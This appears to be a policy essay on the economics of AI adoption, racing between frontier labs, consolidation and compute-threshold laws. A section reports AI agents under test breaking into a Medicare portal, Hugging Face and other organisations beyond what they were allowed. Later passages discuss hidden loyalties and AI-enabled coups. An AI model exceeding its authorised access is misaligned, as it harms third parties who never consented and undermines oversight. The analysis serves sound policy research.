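### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu, who forecast that AI would add only about 1% to output in ten years, has also studied how fast a country should adopt a technology that would add much more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it would then suffer damage each year, and some could not switch back.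 Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes one less likely. Let A be a sector's yearly output with AI and B its output with the old technology, growing at rates g_A and g_B. Society discounts the future at a rate r. The chance that AI is the harmful kind is μ, and if it is, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's AI output. A sector should adopt AI once

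A − B > μλη × [B/(r − g_B) + (δ − 1)A/(r − g_A)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using AI. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything it would lose from then on. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the right side shrinks. Sectors therefore switch in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that AI is safe.

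The 2023 working-paper version gives an example in which AI has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, a disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half the sectors using AI are stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The chance that AI is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If AI improves by 2.6% a year and the old technology by 2%, the last sectors should adopt AI after about 40 years. If AI improves by 3.8% a year, they should wait almost 60.

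Under Jones's rule, faster growth justified more risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because they assume that the damage grows along with the technology's productivity, as it might if better AI also wrote more convincing disinformation. They discount the future at 4% a year, so a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss (1 ÷ 0.014), and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times the first year's loss. Faster growth therefore makes being stuck with the damage much worse, while another year's delay still gives up only one year's extra output.

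The formula also implies that the faster technology should enter its first sectors after about 9 years, against 18 for the slower one, because its advantage builds up sooner. Its adoption falls behind the slower technology's only from around year 22.

Some of the delay comes from assuming that AI starts out no better than what it replaces. If AI were 20% more productive at the start, the slower version should enter its first sectors in year 3 and its last sectors about eight years earlier than in the original example. The growth result also requires large damage. If AI's output would exceed the damage even after a disaster, faster growth can favour faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that adoption could be faster if rules prevented misuse, and that nobody has good estimates of the numbers they need.

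### Taxes and limits by sector

Left alone, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a flood of AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

Acemoglu and Lensman would ideally set a tax on each sector's use of AI equal to the expected damage that its firms do not pay for. Suppose AI improves by 2.6% a year and firms in one sector do not pay for damage equal to the sector's whole AI output. Their formula gives a tax of about 36% of that output at the start, falling to 15% after 20 years without such damage. The government would have to know the likely damage in every sector, which would be hard when experts cannot agree on the total.

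A single tax rate for every sector requires less knowledge, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. It works perfectly only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Under the alternative, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, the government bans AI in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets safer sectors use it freely. In their simplified economy, some version of the sandbox always does better than no rules, and adding a uniform tax can improve it.

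These policies limit how widely people use AI without slowing the labs. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that AI improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and that it does no harm until someone uses it.

### Learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption that a country learns about AI's harms at the same speed whether everyone uses AI or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, calls this kind of learning "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, in which a harm can be discovered only once people use the technology.

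A small example similar to his model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30, for a net loss of 20. Using it for one period without knowing whether it is harmful has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Suppose first that society learns whether AI is safe after one period, whether or not it uses AI. A society that waits will use AI only if it is safe, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A society that starts at once loses 2 on average in the first period and gains the same 6 in the second, for a total of 4, so waiting is better. Now suppose that society can learn whether AI is safe only by using it. A society that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Because use has a negative expected value, it never starts and gets 0, while starting at once is still worth 4.

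The table also includes the case in which a society that starts using AI can never stop, so a harmful AI does damage in both periods.

| | Start now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the harm, and use can stop | 4 | 6 |
| Time reveals the harm, but use can't stop | −4 | 6 |
| Only use reveals the harm, and use can stop | 4 | 0 |
| Only use reveals the harm, but use can't stop | −4 | 0 |

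Early use is better than waiting only when people can't learn about the harms any other way and can stop if they find bad ones. Stopping is realistic for a closed model such as Fable 5, but not for a model whose weights others have copied.

In practice, governments learn about harms both by waiting and by use. Suppose that use always reveals a harmful AI, and that tests done while waiting catch it with probability s. If the tests find nothing, society goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − s) × 20, or 8s − 2. That is more than 4 only if the tests catch more than three-quarters of harmful systems. Better testing strengthens the case for waiting, as long as someone runs the tests.

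Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in the world as in the lab, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A chatbot may make pupils lazy at first but teach them more once schools adapt, and a social media algorithm may seem harmless until millions of people use it. Epic's sepsis tool fits his argument because it did well in the company's tests but badly in hospitals.

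In Gans's model, a small trial often fails to combine the advantages of waiting and use, because the chance that harm shows up equals the share of possible use that people have taken up. If they use AI at a tenth of the possible scale in the example above, a first period without visible harm lowers the chance of harm only from 40% to 37.5%. That is still too high to go ahead, so the trial loses 0.2 and gives the government no useful information. But if a trial of that size revealed the truth for certain, it would be worth 5.8, nearly as much as learning the truth without any loss, and 5 even if use could not be stopped.

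Some harms show up in small trials. A trial in one Turkish high school showed that an ordinary chatbot could damage pupils' learning. Mass unemployment would not, because it depends on what many firms do at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea of learning from small trials to companies deciding whether to adopt AI while it keeps improving. A cheap pilot teaches a company something about its own organisation that waiting would not, and the company can still decide against full deployment.

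Gans finds that a partial trial can be worthwhile even if it is irreversible and loses money on average. In the example, if the chance of harm is 35%, a trial that uses AI in about 46% of cases and expands only if nothing goes wrong is worth about 1, compared with 0 for never using AI. If the chance of harm is 40%, no irreversible trial is worthwhile. He also wants governments to fund kinds of AI that the market neglects, because a country can abandon a harmful design more easily if it has another to switch to.

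His argument covers harms that people survive and can respond to, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It does not support learning by use when a system might cause a catastrophe, because people might not survive the first bad result or be able to respond to it.

### Caps and speed limits

Both models assume that the government sees all the available evidence. In practice a lab learns about its systems first and may not share what it finds. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo therefore look for a rule that works as well as possible however much or little a lab learns. They assume that the lab wants to take the technology further than society does and that nobody can unlearn a technology once a lab has developed it.

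Their main result is that the best rule is a fixed fee plus a hard cap on development, which might be a limit on the computation used in training. Because the fee is the same however far the lab goes, it does not affect when the lab stops. If the lab finds something alarming enough to make it stop before the cap, society would want it to stop too. At the cap it has to stop, however confident it is.

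The cap is needed because of what the paper calls weak optimism. Suppose a technology would benefit society by 10 if safe and cost it 100 if not, but the lab would bear only a tenth of the loss. The lab will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, while society should continue only if it is below about 9%. If several months without harm lower the lab's estimate from 40% to 30%, the lab is sincerely more confident, but it should still stop. An outsider can't distinguish this confidence from the well-founded kind, so without a cap society's losses can be unlimited. If the regulator is also learning, the cap should move, but only in response to what the regulator itself knows. This gives governments another reason to employ their own testers.

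Koh and Sanguanmoo keep an ordinary probability that the technology is harmful and assume the worst only about what the lab will learn. This avoids much of the excessive caution of the usual worst-case rule.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. With both, the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a lab may scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. The lab pays nothing below the limit. If it goes more slowly, it does so to keep the option of stopping on bad news, which also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules that hold up whatever the lab learns and wants, this is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. That property is valuable, given how quickly Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

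Amodei's waiting period resembles such a speed limit, particularly because a regulator could extend it. But it would limit only how often a lab can build on a new model, so a lab could make one enormous advance, wait 90 days and make another. He would have to rely on his capability thresholds to address that.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In their draft of 2 June 2026, they say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and people have learned a great deal from further scaling.

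### Where the harms of 2026 came to light

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that this and unauthorised access to other Australian government sites happened during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

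Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests of the models' hacking ability. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that a research model used only inside OpenAI was responsible for most of the breach. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. It says that none of its own customers' data was affected and that the test conditions differed from those of its products.

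Other labs have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations in faulty tests going back to April. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item that gives little detail.

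All of these harms arose in testing or training, not from customers using a product. The adoption models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans do not account for them, because in both an AI that nobody has adopted does no damage and the only drawback of laboratory study is delay. But testing an agent that can act on other people's computers is a kind of use, and the people it harms have not agreed to take part. These breaches could still have happened if hospitals and banks had adopted AI at half the speed, or if the labs had delayed every release by a year. Koh and Sanguanmoo's models fit better because their limits can apply to development inside a lab.

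The incidents also raise a problem for Amodei's waiting period, because the breaches happened while labs were training and studying their models. The wait would be safe only if labs could contain their tests. His proposal that labs assess a model's risks before their own staff use it would address this more directly, as would a rule on how labs isolate their tests. A cap on computing power would help less, since a lab below the cap could still run a badly isolated test.

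These cases give some support to learning by doing. The reported damage was limited, and OpenAI promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. Narayanan and Kapoor hope dangerous AI will fail like this, in small ways before large ones. But Hugging Face cannot undo the exposure of code in its private repositories, and a handful of cases is not enough to show that a catastrophe would come with a warning.

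The warnings also arrived late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, reports that OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened. The company found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available email address. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

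Acemoglu and Lensman assume that "no news is good news". For twelve weeks Australia had no news because nobody had told it. Koh and Sanguanmoo were reassured by a similar lack of news when they wrote that AI had done no significant harm. Anthropic's faulty tests had begun by then, but the company did not disclose them until eight weeks later. Koh and Sanguanmoo may still be right that the harm so far is not significant, but nobody outside the labs could have known.

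Late or missing reports especially weaken the argument for learning by use. In the two-period example, starting at once is worth 4 if the government always learns of harm in the first period. If it learns of only half the harmful cases, it sometimes continues using a harmful AI, and the value falls to 0, the same as never using AI. An adaptive speed limit has the same weakness, because a regulator that receives no reports of harm has no reason to tighten it.

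At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify those affected immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and would support laws requiring labs to report such breaches.

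## Whether more frontier labs mean more danger

Every new frontier lab is another place where a test can go wrong, as several did this year. It may also make the existing labs less careful, because they have one more rival. If that effect is strong, a government that welcomes new frontier labs to lower prices also raises the risk of catastrophe. Firms that adapt a model for dentists don't have this effect, since they are not racing to build the strongest model.

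### How a new rival makes everyone less careful

Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some amount of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its care, wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team suffers a disaster.

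Suppose one team considers being slightly less careful. This raises its chance of winning by about the same amount however many rivals it has. The drawback is a greater chance of disaster, but its own carelessness causes a disaster only if it wins, and a team with four rivals wins less often than a team with one. Each new team therefore makes carelessness cheaper for all the others. When the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a level of care equal to

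m/(e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and m is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely careful. When m and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The table shows what their formulas give for teams with maximum enmity, in a field where skill matters twice as much as in the last example.

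| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race, but a team that sees a rival just behind it might lose by being careful. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, with an enmity of one half and m at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

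The model fits today's labs in that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and teams in the model take the most risks when the race is close. Its assumptions that teams choose their level of care once and that a single race settles everything fit less well, because labs release new AI models every few months and can respond to what the others do.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

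In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

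Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if anyone reaches AGI. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 80, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. With five equally matched firms, each can expect

0.7 × 100/5 − 0.3 × 80 = −10

All five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the risk of catastrophe and loses its chance at the prize, so it expects −24 and therefore stays in the race. With two firms, each would expect +11, and with three, slightly less than zero. The example keeps the danger the same for any number of firms, but in the paper's model the danger grows as firms enter, which makes the problem worse.

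This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. The researchers write that firms may support common rules because those rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). A lab can therefore have a selfish reason to want regulation other than shutting out competitors, the motive Sacks alleges.

The paper also gives a reason to be wary of limiting computing power without considering how many firms are competing. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm then has enough for both speed and safety. The researchers suggest that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain might work better than simply taxing computing power. They also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, which could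 lead private firms to be more cautious.

The same trap can arise with only two competitors. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models the United States and China racing towards AGI. Each country would suffer a catastrophe whether it had raced or waited, so the harm from a catastrophe deters neither from racing. In the model, even a serious accident short of extinction does not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. Waiting becomes worthwhile only if the loser keeps something valuable, or if whoever causes the damage bears most of it.

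So far, coming second in AI has paid quite well, since several American labs sell similar models to many customers. Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything may still come true if AI begins to improve itself faster than any rival can match. But in that case, merging all the American labs would leave two racers, one in each country.

### What two, three and four labs would do

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the race between labs. (Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, not the Joshua Gans who wrote about learning by use.) His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the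 value of all of them, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

Delay gives safety research more time, so in the cases that matter here each month of delay lowers the total danger. Gan calculates how much a month must lower it before a lab accepts the delay. He calls this the racing hurdle:

Nr + k(N − 1)s

N is the number of labs, and r is the rate at which they discount the future, 0.25% a month. k measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Gan sets it at 0.075, which gives a lab that is a year ahead about 2.5 times a rival's odds. s is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and the rest is what labs keep even if they lose. This share falls from 0.6 with two labs to 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four, because each new lab adds its own value while the prize stays the same.

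The first term grows with N because a lab that slows down alone removes only its own share of the danger but takes the whole loss from the delay. The second term reflects the incentive to win the prize. With three labs, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total.

A rule that slows all labs together avoids both problems. Each lab's odds of winning stay the same and the labs weigh the whole danger, so the hurdle is only r. The table gives Gan's results.

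| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Four labs reach the maximum the model allows, because it reserves 5% of their computing power for safety. A fifth lab therefore changes nothing.

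Gan also removes each cause of the race separately. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If the prize stayed but each lab fully accounted for the danger its research creates for the others, the risk would be 33%. A perfect liability law between labs would have a similar effect. In this model, the kind of remedy Sacks favours would more than halve the danger but leave it more than five times as high as under a common rule.

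Requiring more safety work would also help less than one might expect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the three racing labs would put the other 75% into capability, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan expects September's White House accord to have little effect on the race because it lets each lab set its own speed.

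These figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they do not estimate the risk from any real lab. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project based on its members' judgement. Gan then chose k, which sets how strongly the prize drives the labs, so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. His model can't show that the prize drives real labs, because he set k to produce the race he had assumed.

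When Gan starts from a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 4%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of k produces the assumed race. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% is below that threshold. Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than that estimate, because the researchers were not asked to assume one.

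The model also leaves out any benefit to customers. The common rule makes the takeoff 51 months longer. By the method used earlier for a one-year pause, that delay would forfeit about 19% of AI's later gains in the slow case and 67% in the fast one. The 6% is therefore the risk the labs would choose if they cared only about their own combined value. A government that also counted customers' gains and the harm to everyone outside the labs might choose a faster or slower pace.

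In the table, the labs share a set amount of danger, so a new lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. The results also change if each lab instead brings its own fixed amount. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so labs would slow down slightly once there were more than three. Total risk still rose with each added lab in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, but he has not proved that it always rises.

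Gan's model gives each new lab its own computing power, while the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divides a fixed amount among all the firms. Gan's model better fits a newcomer with fresh money, and the other better fits existing labs merging or splitting up. In both models, more labs mean more danger, but how much more depends on numbers nobody has measured.

### Open findings and hidden models

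Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every lab to publish all its findings about capability immediately. The labs would then share a single frontier, and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring all of them closer to the danger, so a lab that slowed down would delay everyone. In the model, each lab then makes the same trade-off between delay and danger as under a common rule, and slows to the same pace.

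Real releases are far from this. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and labs keep much of their best work private. Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how the lab trained it. Foreign rivals can read whatever American labs publish, which Gan's model leaves out. A law requiring publication would be hard to enforce, because each lab would gain by hiding its most valuable discovery. Inspectors would have to look for hidden research, much as they would under a speed limit.

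*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two firms would slow down without a law requiring it. The paper assumes that each firm can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and that safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's AI models get ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

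Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 12%, that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that the danger does not depend on how far ahead of safety the firms are. (These numbers are invented.) The model then gives these results:

- If the yearly risk of disaster is below 4%, the firms can't keep to a safe pace, because each gains by racing whatever the other does.
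- If it is between 4% and 10%, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

A moderate danger can therefore be harder to manage than a severe one, because it does not frighten the firms enough. Faster safety research reduces the danger directly and also helps with this problem. If safety advanced three-quarters as fast as a racing firm, the limits would fall from 4% and 10% to 2% and 5%.

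In the middle range, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. This threat is weaker if a firm can hide its best models. In the example, if the firms discount the future at 10% a year and the risk is 4.5%, a firm gains by cheating once it can hide its progress for more than about 17 months. At a risk of 7%, it would have to hide its progress for more than nine years. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the risk is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

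Labs keep some strong models to themselves, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Embedded evaluators and early reports on internal models would make cheating easier to detect, which might help even without a legal limit on speed. But the paper covers only two firms, and in an industry of five, each firm would have to watch four others.

Fudenberg and Koh's advice on information seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The advice differs because Armstrong's teams can use the information only to decide how many risks to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to enforce a truce. Publishing measures of progress, as OpenAI does, may intensify an unregulated race, but an agreement to slow down would need such information.

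### Evidence that rivalry makes labs less careful

The best test would compare each lab's safety work before and after a rival caught up with it, but outsiders can't easily measure safety work. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), notes that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, a figure that would combine both kinds of research.

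The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Tan reports that several safety researchers left that year because they thought release schedules had taken priority over safety, and he sees this as a sign that labs are giving up safety to win a race. But OpenAI is the only lab he names as having closed a safety team, and it had been through a bitter leadership fight six months earlier. Either commercial pressure or personal conflict could explain the departures.

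In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. The company moved resources from planned products, rather than from safety work, to speed up its response. This shows how quickly a rival's success can change a lab's priorities, but it isn't evidence that safety suffered.

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause is stronger evidence, because the company cited competition as a reason. But Anthropic and OpenAI held back their strongest models this autumn while their rivals carried on.

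Other fields offer better data. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), studied research on protein structures, a field with objective measures of quality. The most promising projects attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race itself caused much of the loss of quality.

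Aviation suggests that having only a few firms does not ensure safety. Airbus and Boeing have almost no other rivals in large airliners, and governments regulate both closely. Yet two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a US House committee's 2020 investigation found that pressure to compete with an Airbus model had contributed to the failures behind the crashes.

Together, these cases make it likely that rivalry leads people to rush, including at AI labs, but they provide little evidence about whether a fifth lab adds much to the rush that two have already started.

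### The case for one supervised lab

With only one lab in Gan's formula, the hurdle is r, the same as under a common rule. The lab has no rivals to beat and bears the whole danger to its own business, so it slows down without being told to. By his figures, going from four labs to three lowers the risk from 81% to 75%, going to two lowers it to 53%, and going to one lowers it to 6%. Most of the benefit comes from the last merger, which also ends competition on price. Merging five labs into three would add little safety but still cause most of the political trouble of consolidation.

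A single lab would also be easier to supervise. The government is short of experts, and one lab would need one team of embedded evaluators instead of five. Guards would have only one set of the most dangerous weights to protect from spies. If the lab were well ahead of China, it could use some of that lead for safety work without losing customers to an American rival.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China does. Such a project might not slow AI development. Gan assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, so a merger of four equal labs could work twice as fast as any of them does now. This would lengthen the American lead, but a government afraid of China might use the extra speed to race. A single American project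 would make the world safer only if the government were willing to hold it back.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively argued against a single project, mainly because of the power it would give whoever ran it. They thought a single project would reduce racing among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and they were unsure whether it would be harder to steal from.

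### Who would control the only lab

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how that power could be abused. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace them and obey only the head of a government or company. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people later use. A small group with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan a takeover, and nobody else would have a comparable system to detect or resist it. The paper recommends that several institutions share access to the most capable systems and that auditors look for hidden loyalties. Both would be harder if one lab, answering to one president, had all the frontier models and the people best able to examine them.

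Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a slower way to the same result. Competing governments give their leading AI companies special legal treatment, and the companies then buy up much of the economy and become part of the national security state. They could punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to AI, with an effect like that of a national strike. As machines replace workers and soldiers, the rich and powerful would also depend less on everyone else and have less reason to pay for schools or respect elections. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and sees competition policy as a critical defence. He notes that the danger of concentration depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading companies, and so far they have caught up quickly.

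The June order against Fable 5 was a mild example of such a cut-off, because customers could switch to another lab's model. If there had been only one lab, they would have had no alternative.

A single lab would also be a single point of failure. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, because so many organisations relied on the same product. If one lab's models had a hidden fault, every hospital and bank that used them would be exposed to it. With several labs, some customers would use a model trained by a different team with different methods, although labs copy one another enough to share some faults.

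Finally, rivals find one another's mistakes, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published a report the following month. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour and published the results. A government inspector might find the same faults, but would have less reason to publicise them if the government owned the lab.

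A common rule offers much of what supporters of a single lab want without these dangers. In Gan's model, five labs under a common rule go no faster than one lab would, and they can still check one another's work. The case for merging them is strongest if inspectors can't tell when a lab secretly breaks the rule. That is a good reason to find out whether embedded evaluators can catch this before merging the labs. It would be easier to merge five labs a few years from now than to break up a national project whose managers controlled the most powerful technology in the country.

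Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to both the race and the monopoly. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking facts, so that many people can have powerful technology without being at one another's mercy. In nine polls, each naming a different group, he also asked his followers whether they would prefer a ten-year delay in advanced AI or a monopoly over it by that group. Most chose the delay every time. His followers are hardly typical, but the result suggests that people who are enthusiastic about technology may still distrust whoever would control it.

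Defence may not keep up, because putting better ventilation into millions of schools and offices takes many years, while a model that helps someone design a virus might arrive within a year. Buterin acknowledged this problem in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He would begin by making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI computers would need weekly permission from international bodies to keep running, and the permission would have to cover all of them or none, so that nobody could use it to favour one lab.

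## Whether safety rules shut out small and open developers

A rule that binds every frontier lab needs a test for which companies count as one. If the test is too broad, a firm that adapts a model for dentists has to file the same paperwork as a lab trying to build superintelligence. If it is too narrow, a company with no legal duties may release a dangerous model. Most laws so far base the test on training compute, the number of basic calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Many also include company size.

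### Whom the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much training. If it fails to persuade the Commission, it has to evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act sets no minimum revenue for these duties, so a start-up whose model passed the threshold would have them too.

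The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, but it exempts those who release their weights under a free and open licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes used more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training a model further on dental records takes a tiny fraction of that.

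California's SB 53, in force since January, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All of them must publish a report on each new model of this size they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Amendments cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

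New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions now largely match California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency rules and adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that complying will not be a heavy burden. That is probably true for them, but it doesn't address Sacks's complaint that smaller labs can't afford to follow rules that large ones can.

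CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

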